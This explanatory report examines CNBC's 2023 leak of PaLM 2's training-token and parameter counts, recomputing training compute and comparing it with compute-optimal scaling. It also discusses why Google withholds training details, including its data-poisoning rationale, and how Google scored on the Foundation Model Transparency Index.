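# CNBC's May 2023 report on PaLM 2's training data and Google's disclosure practices

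## What did CNBC report about PaLM 2?

PaLM 2 is a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Google announced it on 10 May 2023 as the successor to its 2022 model, PaLM, and used it in the chatbot Bard and about two dozen other products and features. The company did not disclose the model's size or how much text it was trained on. Six days after the announcement, the American business news channel CNBC published both figures in *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023), by Jennifer Elias, who attributed them to internal Google documents. Elias wrote that Google had trained PaLM 2 on 3.6 trillion tokens, up from 780 billion for PaLM, and that the new model had 340 billion parameters, down from 540 billion. Google declined to comment.

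Elias covers Google for CNBC and previously wrote for the Silicon Valley Business Journal, Forbes and Fast Company, according to the trade site Talking Biz News. Elias (2025) was still posting stories about Google and its robotaxi sister company Waymo on the social network Bluesky in November 2025.

### Tokens, parameters and pre-training

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. It can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Software splits text into tokens before training starts. For example, it may split "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able", according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress. Because many words are split this way, a text usually has more tokens than words. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training text for LaMDA,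 a conversational model that Google built before PaLM, had 1.56 trillion words and 2.81 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 tokens per word.

A token count measures how much text a model was trained on but doesn't identify that text. Two models trained on 3.6 trillion tokens each could have learned from quite different books, websites and languages.

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model does with the text it receives. A model's size is its number of parameters, which is separate from the amount of text used to train it, so a developer can reduce one while increasing the other. According to CNBC's figures, Google gave PaLM 2 fewer parameters than its predecessor, PaLM, but trained it on more text.

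Google defines pre-training in its developer glossary as the initial training of a model on a large dataset. A language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely, and repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and adapts the model to a narrower task, typically with hundreds or thousands of examples, according to Google. A figure in the trillions therefore almost certainly describes pre-training, although Elias wrote only of "training".

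### From PaLM to PaLM 2

Google was fairly open about the first PaLM. In April 2022 two of its engineers, Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, gave the number of parameters, the number of chips Google had used (6,144) and the kinds of text in the training data: web documents, books, Wikipedia, conversations and GitHub code. They reported that about 22% of the text was in languages other than English and 5% was code. They also directed readers to a research paper with a datasheet on the training data and a model card, a short public document in which a developer describes a model and its training, tests and limits. Their post doesn't give a token count, but a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 780 billion training tokens for each of PaLM's three sizes, the largest of which has 540 billion parameters.

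Shortly before I/O, Google's annual developer conference, CNBC reported that the company would present PaLM 2 there, which Google had not yet announced. CNBC had obtained internal documents about the keynote address, according to BGR's *Next-gen AI language model will reportedly debut at Google I/O 2023* (2023). The Decoder's *Google to unveil new language model and Bard image AI* (2023) relays CNBC's report that the model would support more than 100 languages, that it could handle programming, mathematics and creative writing, and that Google's internal codename for it was "Unified Language Model". CNBC also described experimental versions of the Bard chatbot with names such as "Big Bard" and "Giant Bard".

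The official announcement, *Introducing PaLM 2*, followed on 10 May. In it, Zoubin Ghahramani (2023), a vice president at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote that the training text spanned more than 100 languages and included scientific papers, web pages with mathematical expressions and a large quantity of publicly available source code. The model would come in four sizes, from smallest to largest: Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn. Gecko was light enough to run offline on a phone.

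Ghahramani's post listed the kinds of data used to train PaLM 2 but not the amounts. It gave no token count or parameter count for any of the model's four sizes. It also named no datasets and gave no percentages for foreign-language text and code like those Google had published a year earlier. TechCrunch's launch coverage noted the missing parameter counts and said the only technical details provided were about Google's own infrastructure, namely its JAX software and TPU v4 chips. At a press briefing before the event, Ghahramani had played down the omission, calling parameter count "not really a useful way of thinking about the capabilities of models".

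### The claims and where they came from

Elias's 16 May article mixes new figures with old ones and much that Google had already made public. Its main factual claims fall into the following groups.

| Claim in the CNBC article | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2's training text | 3.6 trillion tokens | Internal documents |
| PaLM 2's size | 340 billion parameters | Internal documents |
| LaMDA's training text | 1.5 trillion tokens | Internal documents |
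| PaLM's training text | 780 billion tokens | No source given; already public |
| PaLM's size | 540 billion parameters | No source given; already public |
| PaLM 2 is smaller than earlier models | None | Google's public statements |
| Languages | 100 | Google's announcement and CNBC's earlier report |
| Versions of PaLM 2 | Four | Google's announcement |
| Features and products using PaLM 2 | 25 | Google's announcement |

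CNBC reported that PaLM 2 was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. That is about 4.6 times the 780 billion used for the original PaLM, a ratio CNBC rounded up to "nearly five times". The 780 billion figure was already public, so the accuracy of the comparison depends on the leaked 3.6 trillion figure.

The 340 billion figure is less clear because PaLM 2 was a family of four models and Elias did not write which one had that many parameters. Elias probably meant Unicorn, the largest, since the comparison is with the largest PaLM. If so, Google had cut the parameter count by 37%. Elias also wrote that Google had trained the models "on" so many billion parameters, which is a mistake because parameters are part of a model and developers train it on tokens. The article's definition of tokens as "strings of words" is also imprecise, since a token is often less than one word.

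The 1.5 trillion "tokens" that CNBC reported for LaMDA may actually be words, since the figure is close to the word count that Thoppilan and colleagues had published and far below their token count. An outsider cannot tell whether the confusion began in Google's documents or at CNBC.

Google's own statements explained how PaLM 2 could be smaller than PaLM and yet better. CNBC quoted the company on a "new technique", compute-optimal scaling, and attributed the words to a blog post. They are not in the current version of Ghahramani's announcement, which Google notes it updated in September 2023, but they are on a separate product page, Google's *PaLM 2*. There Google describes the technique as scaling the model and its training dataset in proportion to each other, and credits it with faster responses and a lower running cost. So Google had said publicly that PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM. On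 the same page, it describes PaLM 2's training text as "a much larger corpus of different languages" than PaLM's, and the leaked documents added the amounts.

Some of the article is CNBC's own interpretation of these facts. Its opening sentence says the extra training data is "allowing" PaLM 2 to do more advanced coding, mathematics and creative writing. Elias cited no document for that causal link, and Google attributed the improvement to a combination of compute-optimal scaling, a more varied mixture of training text, and a revised architecture and set of training tasks. More data may well have contributed a large part of the improvement, but Google changed both the amount of text and the mixture, and the article doesn't separate their effects.

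Later in the article, CNBC made a bolder claim, calling PaLM 2 "more powerful than any existing model, based on public disclosures". It supported this with token counts of 1.4 trillion for LLaMA, which Facebook's parent company had announced in February, and 300 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. Both counts are right. The survey *Transformer models* (2023) gives the same figure for LLaMA, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives the same one for GPT-3. But these counts measure the amount of training text, and the article did not compare what the models can do, which is what "powerful" means. The qualification about public disclosures also excludes the most obvious rival, GPT-4. OpenAI had released it two months earlier but, as Elias noted in the same article, kept the details of its training secret, so it could not be ranked by published token counts.

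Elias connected the figures to a wider dispute over openness, reporting that Google and OpenAI both cited competition as their reason for secrecy and that research scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi had resigned from Google in February over its lack of transparency.

### How far the sourcing carries

All three of the leaked figures rest on documents that CNBC viewed but did not publish. Elias called them "internal documentation" and "internal documents" without saying how many there were, who at Google wrote them, when, or for what purpose. This is ordinary practice in reporting on leaks, where a fuller description can expose the source. But a plan written before a training run can give different numbers from a record made afterward, and an engineer's log is better evidence than a slide for a sales meeting. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell which kind CNBC saw or check whether the token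 count and the parameter count belong to the same version of the model.

The best evidence in CNBC's favour is its earlier report. Before the conference, CNBC had named PaLM 2 and described its range of languages, based on internal documents, and Google then announced a model of that name trained on text in more than 100 languages. CNBC pointed to this confirmation in its second article. It is good evidence that CNBC had access to genuine Google material, and it makes outright fabrication by a source less likely. It is weaker evidence for the figure of 3.6 trillion tokens, because the earlier documents concerned a keynote and so contained things Google was about to announce anyway. Google meant to keep the token count private, and the figure may have come from different documents and a different person. Elias referred to "the latest documents", which suggests that at least some of them were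 new.

A Google spokesperson declined to comment, which neither confirms nor denies the leaked figures. A company that withholds such figures as a matter of policy has reason to give the same answer whether a leaked number is right or wrong, since correcting a false number would help competitors narrow down the true one. On 25 May, nine days after the article, two of Google's most senior research executives described PaLM 2 again in *Google Research at I/O 2023* (Manyika and Dean, 2023). They again mentioned compute-optimal scaling and an improved mixture of data without giving a count of tokens or parameters.

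Both of the main leaked figures are consistent with Google's public statements. Google had said that PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM, and the leaked count of 340 billion parameters is below PaLM's 540 billion. On its product page, Google also describes a much larger multilingual corpus than PaLM's, which fits a rise from 780 billion tokens to 3.6 trillion. This is weak evidence for the leaked figures, because any parameter count under 540 billion and any token count well above 780 billion would also have matched Google's statements.

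Other outlets repeated CNBC's figures but added no further confirmation. Google had claimed that the model was smaller, which CNBC's documents, if accurate, supported. The trade publication Computing, citing CNBC for the figures, mistakenly reported in *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* that Google had claimed at the launch to have used a smaller training data set, which the figures appeared to refute.

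## Are the leaked figures right, and what do they show?

The leaked figures are plausible, although Google doesn't appear to have confirmed or corrected them. If they are right, Google used about three times as much computation to train PaLM 2 as it had for PaLM, and the increase came from training on more text rather than from using a larger model.

### The size of the training run

According to the leaked figures, PaLM 2 had 4.6 times as many training tokens as PaLM but 37% fewer parameters. To see what the two changes amount to together, one needs the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is:

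training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The reasoning behind the 6 appears in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Google's two models this gives:

- PaLM: 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP
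- PaLM 2: 6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion = 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The result for PaLM matches the 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP listed in the model table of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. PaLM 2 took 2.9 times as much compute to train.

Google had the hardware for this. It trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, each of which it rates at up to 275 trillion operations per second. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of the maximum, according to Epoch AI. At those speeds, the same number of chips would need between 100 and 170 days to train PaLM 2. Google announced PaLM 2 thirteen months after PaLM, so a run of this size was feasible, though that isn't evidence that it happened.

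PaLM 2 took less compute to run than PaLM but more to train, so the calculation also qualifies the CNBC article's reading of the smaller model as a sign that Google's technology was "becoming more efficient". Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or about 680 billion operations for PaLM 2 and 1.08 trillion for PaLM. The saving would offset the extra training compute after about 12 trillion tokens of use. Google was building the model into 25 products and features and might well reach that total, although many of them probably ran on the smaller versions.

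### Compute-optimal scaling

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. Compute-optimal scaling means choosing the model size and amount of text that produce the best model for that budget. Until 2022 most developers favored larger models. In an influential 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

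In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, which later became part of Google DeepMind, came to a different conclusion. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the model's size at each level. The loss fell as the models got larger, then rose because the largest models used up the compute on too little text. The model size with the lowest loss was the best for that amount of compute.

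They also fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. When compute is fixed, raising N means lowering D, so the best choice balances the second and third terms. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should multiply each by about 3.2.

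To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, one of its earlier models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb.

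### Was PaLM 2 compute-optimal?

The table applies the same calculations to the models that CNBC mentioned, and to Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.6 |
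| LLaMA (largest version) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 0.5 |
| PaLM 2 (leaked figures) | 340 billion | 3.6 trillion | 10.6 | 7.3 |

PaLM 2's ratio of training tokens to parameters is more than seven times PaLM's but only about half the optimal ratio under the Chinchilla rule. Under that rule, a model with 340 billion parameters should have 6.8 trillion training tokens. Google could also have followed the rule by using the same compute to train a model with about 250 billion parameters on 4.9 trillion tokens. PaLM 2 was 1.4 times the optimal size for its compute, compared with 3.7 times for PaLM.

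This doesn't disprove Google's claim to have used compute-optimal scaling. Google had said only that it scaled the model and dataset in proportion, and gave no ratio. The best ratio also depends on the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind result, reports that another team found fewer tokens per parameter to be optimal when the data is of higher quality. Google had changed its mixture of text and its training tasks, and experiments on its own data could have led it to a lower ratio. Missing the best ratio by a modest amount also raises the loss only slightly, because the loss changes slowly near its lowest point.

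Some of the uncertainty is unfavorable to Google, however. For Gopher's budget, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an optimal size between 40 billion parameters (60 tokens per parameter) and 70 billion (20 tokens per parameter). They also warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. Their largest experimental models were about a twentieth of PaLM 2's reported size, so applying the rule to PaLM 2 is a long extrapolation. The leaked figures support the claim that Google moved most of the way from PaLM's low ratio of tokens to parameters toward Chinchilla's, but they can't show whether PaLM 2 was optimal for Google's data.

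Developers have since deliberately gone well past 20 tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers do this because extra training produces a small model that needs little compute to run. The Chinchilla rule minimizes only training compute, which matters less when millions of people use the model afterwards.

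### Which version, and which tokens?

All these calculations assume that the two leaked figures describe the same model. The parameter count probably belongs to Unicorn, the largest version of PaLM 2, but the token count may apply to one version or to all four. Google trained each of PaLM's three sizes on the same 780 billion tokens, so the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, had 98 tokens per parameter. If Google did the same with PaLM 2, the four sizes had very different ratios of tokens to parameters and could not all have been compute-optimal.

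It's also unclear whether 3.6 trillion is the size of the dataset or the number of tokens Google processed in training. If it's the size of the dataset and Google went through it twice, the training compute doubles to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the ratio of tokens to parameters doubles to 21, close to the Chinchilla value. If Google used only half of the dataset, both numbers are half what they would be for one full pass.

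LaMDA shows how much a dataset's size can differ from the number of tokens used in training. Thoppilan and colleagues describe a dataset of 2.81 trillion tokens, but *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists only 674 billion training tokens for the largest LaMDA model, and Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion. The hardware details in the LaMDA paper allow a rough check. Google trained the model on 1,024 chips for 57.7 days, and the paper gives a speed of 123 trillion operations per second and a utilization of 56.5%. Google therefore processed about 760 billion tokens if 123 trillion is the speed each chip achieved, or about 430 billion if it is the chip's maximum speed. The 674 billion figure is within this range, so Google probably used about a quarter of the dataset.

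CNBC's figure of 1.5 trillion tokens for LaMDA doesn't match any of these numbers, which strengthens the case that it is a mislabeled word count.

This makes the PaLM 2 figure somewhat less certain. If both numbers came from the same list, 3.6 trillion could also be the size of a dataset, or even a number of words. At LaMDA's rate of 1.8 tokens per word, 3.6 trillion words would be about 6.5 trillion tokens, or 19 per parameter. That ratio would fit Google's claim of compute-optimal training very well, but no other evidence suggests that the figure is in words, and CNBC's figure for PaLM is definitely in tokens. The best reading is still that PaLM 2 was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens.

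Google could confirm or correct the leaked figures in one sentence, but it added no token or parameter counts when it revised Ghahramani's announcement four months after the leak.

### Errors in the article

CNBC's loose definition of tokens as "strings of words" could lead readers to overestimate the amount of text. 3.6 trillion tokens are about 2.7 trillion words at the common rate of three words to four tokens, or 2 trillion at LaMDA's rate.

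A reader could also misunderstand the statement that Google trained PaLM 2 "on" 340 billion parameters. PaLM 2 had fewer parameters than PaLM, so the reader could conclude that Google had used less of some kind of data.

CNBC's most serious error is ranking models by token count. More tokens don't by themselves make a model more powerful. Google trained all three sizes of PaLM on 780 billion tokens, but *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that only the largest scored above chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell different meanings of a word apart. LLaMA is another counterexample, since its largest version was trained on 1.8 times as many tokens as PaLM but with less than a quarter of the compute.

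Training compute is a better guide to capability than tokens alone, because it includes the model's size. PaLM 2 used about 23 times the compute of GPT-3 and 13 times that of LLaMA, the two rivals CNBC named. But it probably used less than GPT-4, for which Epoch AI's database, *Compute-intensive models*, lists an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the PaLM 2 figure. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, but even the low end is above the PaLM 2 figure. Compute doesn't measure ability directly, since better data and design can make up for less of it, but the compute figures don't support CNBC's ranking.

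### How the figures spread

Computing repeated both of CNBC's technical errors, calling tokens "sequential strings of words" and writing that Google had trained PaLM 2 on 340 billion parameters. CNBC's wording, which confused data with parameters, may also explain why Computing reported that Google had claimed a smaller dataset, when Google had claimed a smaller model.

Researchers make similar mistakes. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) says PaLM was trained on 780 billion words, but the figure is in tokens. Hagos, Battle and Rawat (2024), in *Recent Advances in Generative AI and Large Language Models*, write that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on "175 billion words", which appears to be its parameter count. The developers of both models had published the correct numbers, but a reader who suspects an error about PaLM 2 has no official figure to check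 it against.

Epoch AI's entry for PaLM 2 gives 340 billion parameters and 7.34 × 10^24 FLOP, and notes that the parameter count was "leaked to CNBC". The compute figure comes from the same multiplication as above, so it isn't independent evidence that the leak is accurate. Epoch AI rates the entry "Likely", meaning it is 90% confident that the true values are within a factor of ten in either direction.

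An estimate with such a wide margin is good enough for some purposes. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) tried to count the models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. They confirmed 81 and found another 86 that might qualify but whose developers had published too little to tell. PaLM 2 would pass that threshold even if the estimate were ten times too high. But a factor of ten is too wide a margin for finer questions, such as whether Google trained PaLM 2 with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

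## Why does Google withhold training details?

Google withholds training details mainly because of competition. It became more secretive after concluding that OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's research. It has since also cited security, which is a fairly convincing reason to withhold a detailed list of training sources but not a token count.

### The change in 2023

The 2022 paper on PaLM gave the model's size, its token count and the sources of its text. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) repeats the breakdown of sources: 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia.

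At a meeting in February 2023, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told his researchers to hold off sharing their work outside the company. The Washington Post reported this in May, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean's department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now publish only after turning the work into products. Dean's claim about OpenAI had some basis, since OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, a neural-network design Google researchers had published in 2017.

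But the rule doesn't fully explain Google's silence about PaLM 2, since the model was already in Google's products when the company announced it. Google seems to have applied a stricter standard to language models. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, the full Post article, reports that language model researchers had faced tighter limits since December 2022, when executives declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT. One former researcher said that getting a paper approved could take repeated, intense reviews with senior staff.

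Employees were divided. Dean's announcement drew upbeat emoji on the meeting's live stream, and one attendee told the Post that OpenAI had been beating Google at its own game. Others worried that competitors would publish their discoveries first, or that managers would use the policy to bury controversial papers.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI had already withheld the same details of GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the training data only as publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from other companies. It leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

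CNBC reported only the competitive reason for both Google and OpenAI. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever also made a safety argument, telling The Verge that AI would eventually become so powerful that it made no sense to open-source it, according to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. That argument applies to releasing a working model or the means to build one, but much less to publishing a token count, because nobody can build a model from it.

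OpenAI also said it would give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Sharing details with selected outsiders, without publishing them, would answer many of the objections to disclosure.

### El Mhamdi's resignation

CNBC attributed El Mahdi El Mhamdi's February 2023 resignation to Google's "lack of transparency". The Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, published twelve days earlier, used nearly the same wording: "lack of transparency over AI ethics". El Mhamdi's own explanation was more specific and concerned a paper that Google had stopped him from publishing.

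The New York Times covered El Mhamdi's resignation from Google in an article that Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. El Mhamdi was a university professor who worked part-time at Google. In January 2022, Google refused to let him publish a paper arguing that the largest AI models were especially vulnerable to attacks and posed unusual privacy risks. Reviewers asked for substantial changes, but he refused and released the paper through his university, École Polytechnique. He resigned partly over what he called "research censorship" and said the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded" its benefits.

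According to a footnote in the revised paper, Google's approval system had "long stalled" the paper because of one author's affiliation. The paper mainly argues that large models learn from text by huge numbers of people, some of them malicious, and memorize much of it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues survey mathematical results on estimating an average from such data and conclude that a developer can't have both very high accuracy and strong security. They call for a moratorium on large-scale deployment and want regulators to presume that a large model breaks the law until its developer shows otherwise.

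Google has given little explanation. Its spokesman Brian Gabriel told the Times that the company used its AI principles and internal governance to share advances responsibly, and told the Post that it had run a comprehensive review process since 2018. He did not mention El Mhamdi in either statement. The paper's conclusions are sweeping, and reviewers may have had good scientific objections to it, but Google hasn't described any.

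The resignation is evidence that Google was controlling what its researchers could publish well before ChatGPT, but it has little to do with token counts.

### Tighter vetting at DeepMind

In April 2023 Google merged Dean's research group, Google Brain, with DeepMind. Two years later the Financial Times reported that the combined laboratory had tightened its rules for publishing research. Seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before release, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher couldn't imagine Google releasing the transformer paper under these rules.

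Some of the restrictions protected Google's reputation more than its technology. Three former researchers said DeepMind was especially reluctant to publish papers that made Gemini, the model family that succeeded PaLM 2, look worse than its rivals. It also held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing that research probably wouldn't have revealed any of Google's trade secrets.

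Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would still release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily.

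Google may also have lost some researchers because of its secrecy. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for each one who left by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki suggests that the publication rules made DeepMind less appealing, but they can't have been the main cause of the decline. Rivals were offering huge pay packages, and 14% of those who left in the past year went to OpenAI, which is not known for publishing its training details.

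### The reasons Google gave in 2025

Google explained itself item by item in 2025, when it answered questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, as recorded in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. The index, led by Stanford researchers, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Google mentioned data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves, and privacy attacks, in which someone uses the model to recover information about the people whose data it learned from.

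| Information requested | Google's reason for withholding it |
|---|---|
| Largest public datasets | Data poisoning and privacy attacks |
| Largest sources of new human-generated data | Attackers could reconstruct, infer or manipulate the data |
| Outside parties with access to the data | Data poisoning and privacy attacks |
| Largest sources of licensed data, and what Google paid | None |
| Amount of data | None: "We do not disclose this." |
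| Mix of languages | None |
| Length of the training run | None |
| Training compute | Trade secrets and reverse engineering |
| Energy used in training | No standard way to measure it |

The trade-secret reason probably also explains some of the other omissions. An outsider can estimate training compute from the number of parameters and tokens, from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from the energy used, so keeping compute secret means withholding most of these figures. Google named the type of chip but withheld all of these quantities. Google didn't give this explanation, however, and it wouldn't account for the missing details about the mix of languages or the licensed data.

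### What could a rival or attacker do with the information?

Knowing the total token count would barely help an attacker. If someone wanted one token in every million of a 3.6-trillion-token dataset to be malicious, they would need to plant 3.6 million tokens. An attacker who didn't know the total could guess it and then plant several times as many tokens as the guess called for. The mathematics in El Mhamdi's paper also supports this conclusion. When f of N users are malicious, the error that a developer can't rule out grows with f/(N − f), the ratio of malicious users to honest ones, and a token count doesn't reveal how many there are of either.

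A rival would learn only a little more from the token count. It could try to estimate the model's size using the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but that gives 180 billion parameters for PaLM 2, about half the leaked figure, and 39 billion for PaLM, which actually had 540 billion. The rival would still learn how much text Google had been able to collect and thought worth using.

The security argument is strongest for a detailed list of sources. If attackers knew that Google trained on a particular forum, they could post there before Google next collected its pages. They could also guess whose private information the model might have memorized. Google would have to provide a complete list of its public training data to satisfy one of the index's questions, and it has a reasonable case for refusing that one.

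Google's case is weaker for the question about public datasets, which requires only the five largest sources. The index's sample answer is "The Pile and CommonCrawl", two large, well-known collections of text. Learning that Google used a general archive of the web would hardly help an attacker choose a page to tamper with. Anyone can already assume that Google trains on popular websites, and Google publishes the names of its web crawlers so site owners can block them.

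The security argument also doesn't explain the rest of what Google withheld about its data. Outsiders would find it much harder to tamper with a publisher's licensed archive than with a public forum, and Google gave no reason for withholding its licensed sources. The index gives a company credit even for saying that its contracts forbid it to disclose payments, but Google didn't say that. Naming an independent auditor with access to the data wouldn't reveal what the data contained.

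As Google said, model size and compute reveal more together than apart. A rival could use the two figures to work out the number of training tokens, and so learn how Google had balanced size against data and roughly how much computation each answer required. This would have been useful in May 2023, because PaLM 2's leaked ratio of tokens to parameters was well below the one DeepMind had recommended a year earlier, and a rival might have wondered what Google had learned since. But the rival would still have lacked the data, the filtering methods and the architecture, and it could have run its own experiments to look for the best ratio.

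Google also warned of "potential security vulnerabilities through reverse engineering" but didn't explain how they would arise. A count of arithmetic operations doesn't give anyone access to a model's parameters. In another answer, Google called compute an "increasingly flawed proxy" for what a model can do, much as Ghahramani had dismissed parameter counts in 2023. Both claims could be true, since a compute figure could reveal something about method even if it is a poor measure of ability, but the second claim isn't a reason to withhold the figure.

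The competitive argument also weakens with time. DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic papers lasts six months. PaLM 2 is more than three years old and Google replaced it long ago, so its token count can have very little commercial value left, but Google still hasn't published the count.

### The case for disclosure

The people with the most to gain from disclosure, such as authors and publishers, mostly need to know whether their work was in the training data, which a token count wouldn't show. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. The risk of such payments also gives developers a motive to withhold training details, one that Google didn't mention to the index. FOX Business suggested in 2023 that legal liability over copyrighted material could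 be one reason to share less research, though it had no evidence that this was Google's reason.

Disclosure also matters for privacy and bias. Half of PaLM's training text came from social media conversations, and many of the people who wrote them probably had no idea, so they couldn't object. Knowing the mix of languages and sources would help researchers studying bias judge where a model is likely to do badly. Google gave a figure for foreign-language text in PaLM but withheld the mix for Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving a reason.

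Outsiders also need to know whether test questions were in the training data, because a model trained on the questions can score well from memory. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large set of test tasks, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. It also found a minority of the questions from GPT-4's exams in the training data, so it ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. Outsiders know about these problems only because OpenAI looked for them and published what it found.

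A developer can report such overlap without revealing its sources, so neither the risk of poisoning nor the need to protect trade secrets is a strong reason to withhold it. Yet Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they assessed in 2025 disclosed it adequately.

They also argue that companies' disclosures mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, since firms in the same industry disclose very different amounts. In the index's first edition, in 2023, 82 of the 100 criteria were each met by at least one of the ten developers. In 2024, several companies revealed their training compute for the first time. Fewer companies would probably volunteer such information if disclosure were ruinous.

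This is a good reply to the claim that Google can't disclose such things, but it doesn't show that disclosure wouldn't harm Google. Developers met the 82 criteria between them, and no single developer met more than 54. The companies that disclose the most tend to have less to lose. AI21 Labs, for example, reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, about a twelfth of the estimate for PaLM 2. Google's rivals would learn little from that figure. Even AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing its compute by 2025.

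## What does Google disclose about training data now?

Google discloses the kinds of data it uses to train its Gemini models but very little about the amounts. The most informative figure appears to be for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025 and trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Google gave that figure because European law required it to, and the figure is much vaguer than the 780 billion tokens Google volunteered for PaLM.

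### Google's scores on the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company on 100 questions about its leading model, each worth one point. Each question comes with a definition, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer. According to Wan and colleagues, 32 questions in the first two editions were about the resources used to build the model, such as data, labor and compute, 33 were about the model itself, and 35 were about its distribution and use.

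The first edition of Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in October 2023, covered PaLM 2. Two researchers scored each company on what it had made public by 15 September, and the company could then contest its scores. PaLM 2 scored 40 out of 100, against an average of 37. Google earned only 6 of the 32 points for resources but half of the other 68. Its rivals were also weakest on resources. The ten developers together earned 20% of the available points for data and 17% for compute, and only two disclosed their model's size.

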